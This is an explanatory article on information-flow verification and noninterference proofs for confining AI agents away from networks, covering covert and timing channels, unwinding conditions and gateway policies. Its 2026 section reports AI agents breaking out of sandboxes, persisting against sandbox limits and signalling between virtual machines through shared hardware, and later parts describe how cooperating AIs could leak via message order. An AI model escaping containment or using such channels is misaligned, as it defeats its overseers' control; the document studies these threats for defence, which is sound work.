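# Information-flow verification for isolating AI systems from networks and covert channels

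## What it means to confine a program, and why AI raised the question again

Information-flow verification is a branch of computer security in which researchers prove that what happens in one part of a computer system cannot affect what another part observes. If the proof holds, no data or signal passes from the first part to the second. Armed forces wanted this guarantee early, for computers that held both secret and unclassified files. Researchers have since pursued it for operating systems, processors and, lately, the software around AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. A developer might want to give such an agent a hard problem and be certain that nothing it produces can reach the internet.

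A *domain* is a part of a system treated as one party, such as the AI's machine or the driver of a network card. The *flow policy* lists which domains may influence which others. *High* is the side whose information must stay in, and *low* is the side it must not reach. Here the AI is high and the network is low. These labels describe only which way information must not flow, so calling the AI high does not mean it is trusted.

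### Lampson's problem

In the early 1970s, many users shared one large computer and ran each other's programs on it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives private data to a "service", a program owned by somebody else. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer wants the data kept from everyone else, including the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and wanted a solution that would work for an arbitrary program, however badly it behaved.

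Customers can see when a service produces wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Customers who wait for signs of a leak will probably never see any, so they need some assurance before the program runs that it will not leak.

Some of the escape routes that Lampson listed are obvious, such as the service writing the data into its owner's file or sending the owner a message. Others are less obvious. The owner has to receive a bill, and the amount on it can carry information. Locks that stop two programs from using a file at the same time let one program detect what the other is doing. A program that uses the machine heavily slows down other programs, which can detect the slowdown. Lampson pointed out that any such effect, however small, can carry a message, because information theory supplies codes that work reliably over a noisy channel, though perhaps very slowly.

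Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. *Storage* channels use anything the operating system keeps that one program can write and another can read, including file locks. *Legitimate* channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill. *Covert* channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the system. If an AI replaces the service, its answer to the user replaces the bill as the legitimate channel. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to between a few bits and tens of bits, but a page of free text can carry far more.

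Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would protect the customer. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information, as can services like memory paging that a program uses without asking. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and someone has to find and block every channel through it. For covert channels, Lampson proposed that the customer specify in advance how the program may affect them and that the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk traffic. Doing so may reduce performance a lot. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's *capacity*, the maximum rate at which it can reliably carry information, measured in bits per use or per second.

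Lampson also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. This is a serious problem for any defence that starts from a list of channels. Later researchers partly avoided it by trying to prove noninterference instead, which means that the low-security side of a system observes the same thing whatever the high-security side does. Noninterference doesn't require a list of channels.

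### A sender that cooperates

The meaning of *covert channel* has changed since 1973. The term now covers any means of communication that the designers did not intend as one, provided a sender uses it on purpose. Covert channels are either storage channels or timing channels. A *storage channel* uses a value that one domain can change and another can read, so Lampson's file locks now count as covert. A *timing channel* uses how long something takes or when it happens. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) add in *Time Protection* that a timing channel works only if both ends share a notion of time.

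The distinction between storage and timing channels matters because storage channels have been easier to rule out by proof. Ge and colleagues held that a designer can eliminate storage channels completely, and cited an existing proof for the seL4 operating system kernel. They thought the formal methods of the day could not prove that any non-trivial system was free of timing channels. That judgement now looks dated, because Sison's 2026 paper *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes work under way to prove that seL4 has no timing leaks through the processor's internal state. The work relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, so the proof will apply only to chips that meet the contract.

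A *side channel* is the same kind of leak without a willing sender. The usual example is a program in a public cloud whose use of a shared processor reveals its encryption key to another program on the same machine. Ge and colleagues explain that the attacker must synchronise with an uncooperative victim and then filter out the noise. Cooperating parties can agree on a code beforehand and repeat the message as often as they like, which is why a covert channel is the worst case for bandwidth. Some channels work only between cooperating parties. By 2018, for example, researchers knew how to signal through the limited bandwidth of the connections inside a computer, but nobody had shown how to eavesdrop through bandwidth alone.

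An AI suspected of trying to signal should be treated as a cooperating sender, which makes a good deal of existing engineering less reassuring than it looks. Cloud companies, for example, rent out *virtual machines*, software imitations of a whole computer, several of which share one physical machine. In their analysis of the cloud, Ge and colleagues defended only against side channels. They set covert channels aside as impossible to prevent, since customers' machines can communicate with the outside world anyway. That is sensible when every customer has network access, but it leaves open how to isolate a machine that must have no outside communication.

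### Who opens a file, and where the contents go

Ordinary computer security relies on access control, the rules for which programs may open which files. Suppose a reporting program is allowed to read a payroll file and write to a scratch folder. A mail program is allowed to read the scratch folder and send messages to the internet, but not to open the payroll file. The reporting program copies the salaries into the scratch folder, and the mail program sends them out. The operating system checks each access and allows it because it follows the rules.

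Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* described a general flaw in access control, which governs immediate access but ignores the paths that open when programs combine their access rights. Checking the whole collection of rights in advance is also hard. The paper cited a result that, for a common way of describing access rights, no general procedure can decide whether a given program will eventually obtain a given right.

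A program can also transfer information without copying it. Denning and Denning (1977) give a two-line example in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. The program sets y to 1, then changes y to 0 if x is 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y ends up equal to x.

Flow control deals with this by attaching a *label* to data that records who may read it or how far its source is trusted. The label follows the contents. In the payroll case, the copy in the scratch folder would also carry the payroll label, and the mail program's attempt to send it would fail. A system can fix an object's label or let it change as the contents change. Denning and Denning used fixed labels and had the compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, check every flow before the code ran. They offered this as an answer to part of the confinement problem, because the check can prove that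 supposedly public results do not depend on confidential inputs. An exact test is impossible in general, so the check is conservative and rejects some harmless programs. It also covers only flows between storage objects, so covert channels outside them still need controls while the program runs.

Denning's lattice gives labels an order. Write X → Y for "information may flow from class X to class Y". Denning argued that any consistent policy makes this relation transitive: if X → Y and Y → Z, then X → Z, since otherwise a program could use two permitted steps to move information from X to Z when the direct flow is forbidden. Transitivity means that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure by itself. Any two classes also have a join, written X ⊕ Y, which is the lowest class that may receive information from both. A figure computed from medical and financial records belongs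 to the join of the two, and may go only where both kinds of record may go. A finite order with such joins and a lowest class is a lattice. If X → Y and Y → X, Denning treats X and Y as one class, since information in either could move to the other.

The Bell-LaPadula rules enforce such an order without looking inside programs. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed them in the early 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the US government, to give military secrecy levels a mathematical form. In Denning's notation, a program with clearance p may read an object a only if a → p, and may write to an object b only if p → b. The usual summary is "no read up, no write down". Together, the two conditions imply a → b, so any flow from a to b through the program is permitted, whatever the program does in between. The rules are crude, because a program cleared for secrets cannot write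 anything public, even the time of day. Bell and LaPadula therefore exempted trusted programs from the write rule, but somebody has to establish separately that those programs deserve the exemption.

Rules like these are reliable only if the software that enforces them is correct, which proof can help establish. A *machine-checked proof* is a mathematical proof written in a formal language so that a program can check every step. Testing covers only the runs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every run of the system it describes. seL4 is a microkernel, the small privileged core of an operating system. According to Ge and colleagues, its proofs connect the binary code the processor executes to a formal model that keeps data confidential, leaving timing aside. The proof on storage channels covers machine state that the kernel touches, so hardware state it doesn't touch could still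 carry a message. People must still judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted and whether the real machine fits the description. The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold for the real machine.

### Five domains

The running example is an AI that answers a user's questions and reads material from the internet. Its developer wants no information to flow back to the internet. The system has five domains.

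| Domain | What it is | May directly influence |
|---|---|---|
| N | the network | I |
| I | the import station, which takes in outside material | A |
| A | the AI | G |
| G | the gateway, which applies the rules on what leaves the AI | A and T |
| T | the user's terminal | G |

The AI and the user may influence each other, but only through the gateway. Nothing may influence N. A request counts as an influence, so the import station cannot ask the network for a web page, and someone outside has to decide what to send in. The policy covers only machines, so a proof about the five domains will not prevent a user from carrying an answer to the network by reading it at T and typing it into a phone.

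Denning's lattice captures half of this policy. A, G and T can all influence one another, directly or in two steps, so they form a single class at the top, with I below it and N at the bottom. Information may flow up but never down, which is what the developer wants for the network. But information flows freely within a class, so the lattice cannot express the rule that the AI reaches the user only through G. That rule requires a policy that is not transitive and a different property to prove, *intransitive noninterference*, under which information may pass from one domain to another only through a named third.

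### 2026 and the argument over sandboxes

Interest in these questions faded when people moved from shared computers to personal ones, and returned with public clouds and phones full of untrusted apps, according to *Stop the leaks*, a summer-school keynote on seL4. In 2026, AI agents reached the internet from research environments that were supposed to restrict them. In July, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In October, OpenAI told its strongest models to attack its rebuilt defences, and agents in separate virtual machines exchanged information through the hardware they shared.

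People disagree about what this implies about the *sandbox*, the ordinary restricted environment in which a program can use only what its operators provide. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two camps: security practitioners, who mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions, and AI safety researchers, who mostly see a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. The safety researchers expect worse as agents learn to reason covertly.

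The first camp has good evidence. In one set of outside tests that OpenAI reported, the operators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. This episode doesn't show how strong a sandbox is, because the environment wasn't isolated. Green (2026), a cryptographer who tries to assess both sides of the dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that one of OpenAI's teams saw a sign of trouble in late May and that the company did not act until July. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They disagree with the practitioners about the future, because they do not think anyone has solved the problem of securing agents that keep getting more capable.

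OpenAI observed in July that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reported a finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not hold an agent skilled at hacking, because it has too many features to attack. Very narrow sandboxes are more credible. ACM Queue's *Drill Bits* describes one in which a program can use the operating system only to read, write and exit. It suits software like compression libraries, which turn an input into an output and keep nothing afterwards. Lampson's first condition was similar, requiring that a confined program have no memory from one call to the next. An agent that works for days with files and tools is far from meeting that condition.

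The escapes in OpenAI's October tests are harder to attribute to carelessness. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents got out of some virtual machines that the company had already hardened. The models had been told to escape, as Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, and they used hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in trying. The tests therefore measure what such models can do when told to escape, but give little evidence of how often one would try unprompted. OpenAI ran them to see how well its new restrictions worked. Under those restrictions, its frontier models have no access to the live internet during training, as Campbell (2026) also reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company considers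 complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

Much of the sandbox argument is about bugs, which can be patched, and OpenAI contributed several patches to open-source software that others use for isolation. The exchange through shared hardware is a different kind of failure, because programs that compete for the same parts of a processor affect each other's speed even when every component works as designed. Lampson described a similar effect in 1973, when those sharing a machine could notice the load on it. OpenAI has added systems to detect covert communication, and Kitson reports that the company says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security. Outsiders will find that hard to check because a successful leak leaves little evidence.

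## Noninterference: the definition of no leak, and how it is proved

The standard definition of noninterference comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It applies to any two groups of users, and proving it rules out every channel between them in the system model.

### The definition

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) bases the definition on a simple model of a computer, which later work on operating systems has adapted. A domain performs an action, such as a request to the operating system, and sees an output, and the computer moves to a new state. The current state and the action determine both the output and the new state. The machine is therefore deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting state always give the same results.

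| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s₀ | the state in which the machine starts |
| dom(a) | the domain that performs action a |
| output(s, a) | what that domain sees when it performs a in state s |
| step(s, a) | the state that follows |
| α | any finite sequence of actions, by any domains in any order |
| run(s, α) | the state after all the actions in α, starting from s |
| u → v | the flow policy lets domain u influence domain v |
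| purge(α, v) | what remains of α after deleting every action by a domain that may not influence v |

The machine is secure for the policy if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

On the left, all the domains act, and then one domain, the observer, performs a and sees the result. On the right, the machine restarts, only the domains that may influence the observer act, and the observer performs the same a. The two results must match. Rushby describes a as an experiment by which the observer tries to learn something about α. Comparing one output is enough, because every earlier output in a run is the last output of some shorter run. In the five-domain system, only N may influence N, so purging for N deletes every action by the AI, the gateway, the user and the import station.

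An equivalent form of the definition compares two runs. If two sequences α and β become identical when purged for v, then any action by v must give the same output after α as after β. The definition implies this because both outputs equal the output after the purged sequence that α and β share. Conversely, setting β to purge(α, v) in the two-run form gives the original definition. For the network, this means that if N takes the same actions in two runs, N receives the same outputs in both, whatever the AI did in each.

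Now suppose that A and N number their messages from one shared counter, which starts at 1. N draws a number, then A draws one, then N draws again, so N receives 1 and 3. Purging for N deletes A's draw, so in the purged run N receives 1 and 2. N's last output differs between the two runs, so the machine is insecure, even though both domains had permission to use the counter. *Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a tool for checking operating system interfaces, works through the same fault in a system call that gives new threads consecutive numbers.

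N learns only how many numbers A drew, but the definition forbids even small leaks. N must not even learn that A was active. The definition also covers every sequence α, so nobody has to predict what an AI would try to do.

A noninterference proof covers only what the model counts as an output. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function covers all the information the system gives a user. They noted that users can presumably get information in other ways, outside the system, but didn't try to describe them. They split the work into four stages: finding out what security a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system, and verifying the model. Only the last stage is purely mathematical, and a mistake in any of the first three can result in a correct proof of the wrong thing.

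### Why a log of one run settles nothing

In the log of the shared-counter run, N receives 1, A receives 2 and N receives 3. A different machine, which gives N only odd numbers and A only even ones, each in order, can produce the same log. This second machine is secure because N's numbers never depend on A. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which machine produced it.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes this difficulty in a general form. It calls the record of one run a trace. Some security rules, such as a rule that the system never writes to the network after reading a file, can be checked on each trace separately. Noninterference can't be checked this way, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. The paper calls a property of a system's whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. A limit on the average response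 time over all runs is another example, since no single slow run violates it.

For a deterministic machine, two finite runs are enough to show a violation. A tester can run the machine, reset it, repeat N's actions exactly while changing A's, and compare what N sees in the two runs. Any difference means the machine leaks. Testing cannot prove noninterference, however, because finding no difference rules out a leak only for that pair of runs, and there are infinitely many pairs.

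The same observation leads to a proof method called *self-composition*. The prover places two copies of the system side by side, gives both the same low actions and lets the high actions differ. Noninterference of the original system then becomes a property of single runs of the doubled system, that the two low outputs always match, which standard tools for single runs can check. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method works for every property whose violations always show up in some fixed number of finite runs, using that number of copies.

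Monitoring a system in use is harder. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) points out that standard monitoring methods cannot handle noninterference, and presents monitors that compare several runs. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) shows that checking Goguen and Meseguer's property needs very little memory when the system is deterministic and the log is arranged as a tree. The main obstacle is that the log has to contain runs that match in everything low did and differ in what high did. An AI agent that works for days on changing material may never produce such a pair.

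A monitor that watches a single run can still enforce a cruder rule, like the ban on network writes after file reads, but such a rule covers only the events it specifies. When A draws from the shared counter, it neither reads a file nor writes to the network, so the monitor would not flag the draw.

### Three conditions on single steps

A direct proof would have to deal with infinitely many sequences of actions. *Unwinding conditions* reduce the problem to single steps. The prover first decides, for each domain u, which states look alike to u. A natural choice is to count two states as alike if everything u can read has the same contents in both. The choice must be an equivalence relation, so that, for example, if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. Rushby then requires three things:

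- *Output consistency*: if s and t look alike to dom(a), then output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- *Step consistency*: if s and t look alike to u, then step(s, a) and step(t, a) look alike to u, for every action a.
- *Local respect*: if dom(a) may not influence u, then s and step(s, a) look alike to u.

Output consistency means that u cannot tell apart two states that the proof counts as alike for u. Step consistency means that taking the same action in two such states leads to states that are also alike for u. Local respect means that a domain with no permission to influence u cannot change anything u can see.

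The proof that these conditions imply noninterference is by induction on the length of α. The claim is that if s and t look alike to u, then so do run(s, α) and run(t, purge(α, u)). If α is empty, neither run changes the state, so the claim holds. Otherwise, let a be the first action in α, and assume the claim holds for the rest of α.

Suppose first that dom(a) may influence u. Purging keeps a, so both runs perform it. The two new states look alike to u by step consistency, so the assumption covers the remaining actions.

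Suppose instead that dom(a) may not influence u. Purging deletes a, so the first run moves to step(s, a) while the second stays at t. By local respect, step(s, a) looks like s to u. Since s looks like t to u, step(s, a) does too, and the assumption again applies to the remaining actions.

That proves the claim. If both runs start in s₀, the full run and the purged run therefore end in states that look alike to u. By output consistency, any action of u gives the same output in both states, which is the definition of security.

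Because each condition concerns a single action, a person or an automatic solver can check a system one call at a time. Rushby also proved the converse, that every secure machine has some definition of "looks alike" that meets all three conditions. One such definition counts two reachable states as alike to u if no future actions could lead u to see different outputs. So if the conditions fail, either the machine leaks or the prover has chosen an unsuitable definition of "looks alike".

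The induction also proves more than the definition requires. The definition starts both runs in the same state, so it protects what high does but not the data already in the machine. Suppose an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are in memory from the start. A machine that sent them to the network in every run would satisfy the definition, because deleting the AI's actions would not change what was sent. But the inductive claim covers any two starting states that look alike to u. If starting states with different weights look alike to N, then N cannot learn the weights. For the seL4 kernel, *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2012) adopted a stronger definition of this kind, which allows the two runs to start in different states.

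### The shared counter, checked and repaired

The unwinding conditions show that the fault is in the shared counter. The machine's state is a single number c, and each draw returns c and raises it by one. Because N's draw returns c, output consistency lets the prover treat two states as alike to N only if they have the same c.

The repaired machine gives each domain its own counter, c_A and c_N, both starting at 1. N's draw returns 2c_N − 1 and raises c_N by one. A's draw returns 2c_A and raises c_A by one. This is the odd-and-even machine, and it still never issues the same number twice. Two states now look alike to N if they have the same c_N.

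| Condition, for observer N | One shared counter | One counter for each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Output consistency | Holds: N's draw returns c, which is equal in states that look alike | Holds: N's draw depends only on c_N |
| Step consistency | Holds: equal values of c stay equal after the same draw | Holds: N's draw raises equal values of c_N equally, and A's draw leaves both alone |
| Local respect | Fails: A's draw turns c into c + 1, and N can tell the difference | Holds: A's draw changes only c_A |

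With the shared counter, output consistency leaves no better choice of "looks alike", so the machine has to change. The repair loses some information, because the numbers no longer show whether A's message or N's came first, but that order is exactly what had to stay hidden.

Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues recommend the same kind of repair for operating systems, giving each domain its own set of names. Some earlier systems instead kept one counter and encrypted its values before giving them out. In practice this leaks a negligible amount, but it violates noninterference, and verifying it would require reasoning about probabilities. Sharing a resource that can run out, such as memory, also violates local respect, because one domain's use can make another's request fail. A fixed quota for each domain removes this dependence, but a quota that is too high wastes memory and one that is too low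 limits what programs can do.

The counter is also an example of what the Bell-LaPadula rules leave out. Rushby proved that "no read up, no write down" implies noninterference if the system enforces the intended meanings of "read" and "write". That means an action's output and any new value it stores may depend only on what the acting domain may read, and the action may change only what the domain may write. The original model applied its rules to the objects it listed, such as files, but not to the enforcement mechanism's own tables. Two of the operations that Bell and LaPadula published for changing those tables allowed leaks. A message counter inside the operating system is easy to overlook in the same way, but the unwinding conditions would expose it because they apply to the whole state.

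### Choices the specification leaves open

So far, the state and the action have determined every result. But specifications often leave choices open, for instance by requiring a call to return a free page of memory without specifying which one. Programmers then *refine* the specification, narrowing the permitted behaviours step by step until they have a program that a computer can run. Refinement preserves any property of single runs, since removing runs cannot introduce a bad one. Ryan (2001) warns in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that it tends not to preserve security properties.

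In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and the specification leaves the choice open. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the value of h, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs h is a refinement of this specification, because it does only what the specification permits, but it reveals the secret every time.

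One definition for such systems, *generalised noninterference*, requires that for any two runs, there is a third that combines the high inputs of the first with everything a low observer saw in the second. The low observer's view is then compatible with any high inputs. Refinement can break this condition by removing the third run. The condition also ignores probability. Suppose a system outputs a secret bit h in 98% of cases, 0 in 1% and 1 in the remaining 1%. Every combination of h and output is possible, so the condition holds, yet an observer who guesses that the output is h will be right 99% of the time.

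Monitoring also gets harder, because to find a violation a monitor would have to establish that the third run does not exist, and that run may still appear later. According to *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), properties that combine "for all runs" with "there is a run" in this way are generally impossible to monitor without further knowledge of the system.

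A stricter approach is to forbid any nondeterminism that low can see. *Observational determinism* requires that if two runs look alike to low at the start, they look alike throughout. Refinement cannot break this because it only removes runs, and every remaining pair already met the condition. Murray and colleagues took a similar approach for seL4 and proved that refinement preserves their version of noninterference, so they could prove it for a short specification and carry the result over to the much longer program. To do this, they had to rewrite the parts of the specification whose open choices might conceal a dependence on confidential data. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues also require determinism. They suggest letting the calling program choose the memory page, or writing the rule for choosing it into the specification.

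An AI that picks its words at random causes no problem, because its choices are high's actions and the definition covers every sequence of those actions. The problem arises only when the rest of the machine makes choices that N can observe.

### Programs that hang, and observers with clocks

In Rushby's model every action leads to a next state, so every action finishes. Real programs can run forever without producing anything, and whether they do may depend on a secret. Many tools that check programs for leaks ignore this and enforce *termination-insensitive* noninterference, which allows a program to reveal information by failing to finish. The traditional excuse was that a program that either finishes or hangs leaks at most one bit.

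That excuse holds only if the program outputs nothing before it finishes, as Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008). Their counterexample publicly outputs increasing numbers and hangs when it reaches the secret, so the last number reveals the whole secret. On a 3 GHz computer, a 32-bit secret leaked in under six seconds. Three well-known checking tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, all accept such programs.

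Askarov and colleagues also proved that no program satisfying the termination-insensitive property can leak a secret fundamentally faster. After t outputs, an observer can distinguish at most t + 1 cases, so the time needed to reliably reveal a secret doubles with every extra bit. They estimated that leaking a 50-bit credit card number would take about 18 and a half days, and a 128-bit encryption key would take too long to be practical.

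This bound is reassuring for a randomly chosen key, but less so if the sender cooperates, because a cooperating sender can settle for a short message. A run with a million outputs could still carry about 20 bits, and further runs could carry more. For an AI that might be trying to signal, it seems safer to rule out hanging. Murray and colleagues' noninterference proof for seL4 does this by relying on an earlier proof that every system call finishes.

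An observer waiting for a silent program must at some point conclude that it has hung. In Askarov and colleagues' experiment, a second process checked the output periodically and drew that conclusion when the value stopped changing, in effect using a crude clock. A better clock can reveal more. If the machine's clock counts the actions performed so far and N can read it, the clock is another shared counter. A's actions advance it, so local respect fails for the same reason as before.

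An ordinary clock runs at the same rate whatever A does, but N can still use it to detect the load that A puts on the machine, as in Lampson's covert channels. If the model's outputs don't include time, a proof can be correct even though the real machine leaks in this way. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues therefore exclude timing from their guarantee, along with sound and energy use.

### Whether the property is too strict

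Many useful systems cannot satisfy noninterference between all their parts. A login screen has to reveal whether a password was correct, and that answer depends on the stored password. A hospital may want to publish averages computed from confidential records. Ryan notes that strict secrecy levels are too rigid even for the organisations that use them, because those organisations need ways to lower a file's classification or let someone see it in an emergency.

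The objection would be decisive if noninterference had to hold between an AI and its user, since an answer that did not depend on the AI would be useless. But Goguen and Meseguer treat a policy as a set of separate assertions, each of which names a group that must not affect another group. The developer chooses the assertions. One of their examples is isolation, under which nothing flows into a group or out of it. The developer in the running example needs only one direction:

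{I, A, G, T} does not interfere with {N}

This is the policy that nothing influences N. It doesn't limit what the network sends in, and the AI can read all of it and write answers of any length to the user.

Under this property, the import station cannot request web pages, request a new copy of a damaged file, or even confirm to the network that a delivery arrived. An AI working on a mathematical problem with a library of papers might still manage well, but one that is supposed to book flights could not do its job. The property is therefore too strict for some tasks, and the developer can usually tell which ones in advance.

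For N, the ordinary definition is sufficient, because no chain of permitted influences leads to N from any other domain. The AI may influence the user's terminal, T, but only through the gateway. Ordinary purging for T would delete all of the AI's actions, so the definition would require the user to see the same thing whether or not the AI had answered. Rushby concluded that the ordinary definition has no useful interpretation for policies like this. These policies need a different purge that keeps any AI action the gateway has had a chance to pass on.

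## Permitted release through a gateway

Suppose the developer now wants the AI to publish some of its results. The flow policy gains one entry, G → N, which lets the gateway send approved messages to the network. The AI still has no permission to influence the network directly.

Plain noninterference rejects every useful system of this kind because purging for N deletes all of the AI's actions, which is also why it failed for the user's terminal. Suppose A writes "theorem proved" into an outbox, G releases the outbox's contents, and N reads its mail. N reads "theorem proved" in the full run but nothing in the purged run, where G releases an empty outbox. The outputs differ, so the machine fails, as does any machine on which G ever passes on something A wrote. Rushby pointed out that such a policy makes sense under the plain definition only if the middle domain consists of two isolated halves,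 one that receives and one that sends, but a gateway split this way could never publish anything it received.

Adding A → N to the policy would remove the failure, but it would let the AI write to the network directly. Denning's lattice also permits this, because the arrows now run in a loop from N through I, A and G back to N, which puts these four domains in one class. T already shares a class with A and G, so all five domains are in the same class and the policy forbids no flow between them.

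### Keeping what the gateway could pass on

Goguen and Meseguer saw the problem but later recognised that their first solution was wrong. Rushby credits the first satisfactory solution to Haigh and Young (1987), in *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT*. They delete an action by A only if G does not act afterwards, so whether N may learn of an action depends on what happens later in the run.

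Rushby's 1992 report made this precise with a function called sources. For a sequence of actions α and an observer u, sources(α, u) is the set of domains from which information may reach u in the course of α. Write a·α for the action a followed by the sequence α. Then:

sources(empty, u) = {u}

sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) → v for some v in sources(α, u)

sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u), otherwise

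The *intransitive purge*, ipurge(α, u), goes through the sequence and keeps an action only if its domain belongs to the sources of the sequence that starts with that action. The definition of security is the old one with the new purge:

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, ipurge(α, dom(a))), a)

Suppose A writes a first result, G releases the outbox, A writes a second result, and N reads its mail. The purge for N is easiest to work out backward from the last action.

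| Action, from last to first | Sources of the actions after it | Does ipurge keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4. N reads its mail | N | Yes, since N may influence itself |
| 3. A writes the second result | N | No, since A may not influence N |
| 2. G releases the outbox | N | Yes, since G may influence N |
| 1. A writes the first result | N and G | Yes, since A may influence G |

The purged run consists of actions 1, 2 and 4. If N checks its mail again, it must get the same reply whether or not A wrote the second result. A machine passes this test if only G can look into the outbox, but fails if N can see how many messages are waiting, because N would count one in the full run and none in the purged run.

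Rushby accepted Haigh and Young's definition but argued that their method of proving it was unsound or nearly useless, because it kept step consistency unchanged. Two states that differ only in the contents of the outbox look alike to N, but N's mail differs once G releases the outbox, which step consistency forbids. A prover could satisfy the condition by treating the outbox as visible to N, but the proof would then succeed even for a machine that wrongly lets N read the outbox directly.

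Under Rushby's repair, *weak step consistency*, if the two old states look alike to both u and dom(a), the domain that acts, then the two new states must look alike to u. States with different outboxes do not look alike to G, so the condition no longer applies to them. Output consistency and local respect are unchanged. Rushby had a computer check the proof that the three conditions together imply security, and showed that the new definition agrees with the old one for transitive policies.

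The theorem also gives a simple test for machines that control access to storage, provided that "read" and "write" have their intended meanings. If one domain can write to a location and another can read it, the policy must allow the first to influence the second. In the example, A writes to the outbox and G reads it, then G writes to the mailbox and N reads it. A must not be able to write to any location that N can read.

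### An order of events that neither gateway knew

In 2007 the computer scientist Ron van der Meyden objected that this definition accepts some machines it should reject. In *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues give a small example that carries over to AI. Suppose the developer runs two AIs, A₁ and A₂, that are not allowed to influence each other. Each has its own gateway, G₁ or G₂, and both gateways are allowed to send to N. Each AI writes one message, and then both gateways act. After that, the machine shows N a 1 if A₁ wrote first and a 2 if A₂ did.

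The intransitive purge keeps all four actions in their original order, so the definition lets N learn that order. But the policy lets G₁ know only what A₁ did, and G₂ only what A₂ did, so the gateways could not work out which AI wrote first even if they pooled their knowledge. In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, van der Meyden (2008) expressed the intuition that anything one party knows about the others should already be jointly known to the parties that can affect that party. Cooperating AIs could use the order of their messages as a signal that neither gateway could inspect.

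The proposed replacement is *TA-security*, where TA refers to the transmission of information about actions. It defines the most that a domain u may know after a sequence of actions. Here αa means the sequence α followed by the action a:

ta(empty, u) = empty

ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) → u

ta(αa, u) = ta(α, u), otherwise

When G₁ acts, N becomes permitted to know that G₁ acted and everything G₁ was permitted to know at that moment. The ta value for u records what u is permitted to know, and a machine is TA-secure if any two sequences with the same ta value for u also look the same to u. In the example, G₁ is permitted to know that A₁ wrote, and G₂ is permitted to know that A₂ wrote, whichever wrote first. N's ta value is therefore the same in both orders, so a machine that shows N a 1 or a 2 depending on the order is not TA-secure.

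The objection has little effect on existing proofs that use Rushby's three conditions. Van der Meyden (2015) showed that the conditions are sound for TA-security, meaning that any machine that meets them is TA-secure. A proof that used them to establish the weaker property therefore establishes the stronger one as well. The conditions are also complete, in the sense that a prover can rewrite any TA-secure machine so that its state records every past action, without changing what any domain sees, and then find a definition of "looks alike" that meets the conditions.

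TA-security still lets a gateway pass on information that it was permitted to have but never saw. For example, a gateway could trigger the release of a message it hasn't read, which is a serious gap if its job is to judge the contents. A stricter definition, *TO-security*, lets the gateway pass on only information it has observed. Eggert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide TO-security for every finite-state machine, even for one fixed policy with four domains, whereas a program can check TA-security in time polynomial in the number of states. A developer may still be able to prove TO-security for a particular gateway, and a sensible design would in any case release exactly the text that the gateway examined.

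### What the gateway may release

A proof of intransitive noninterference, in either Rushby's or van der Meyden's version, shows that every flow from A to N passes through G. Nothing the AI does after the gateway's last action can affect the network. The developer can then concentrate on the gateway, which may be small enough to verify by itself.

The proof does not cover the content that G releases. The intransitive purge keeps an action by A if G does anything afterwards. A machine that sends A's message to the network even though G rejected it can still satisfy the definition, because G acted after A wrote. So can a machine that copies to the network every answer G passes to the user, which is a good reason to give the network its own gateway.

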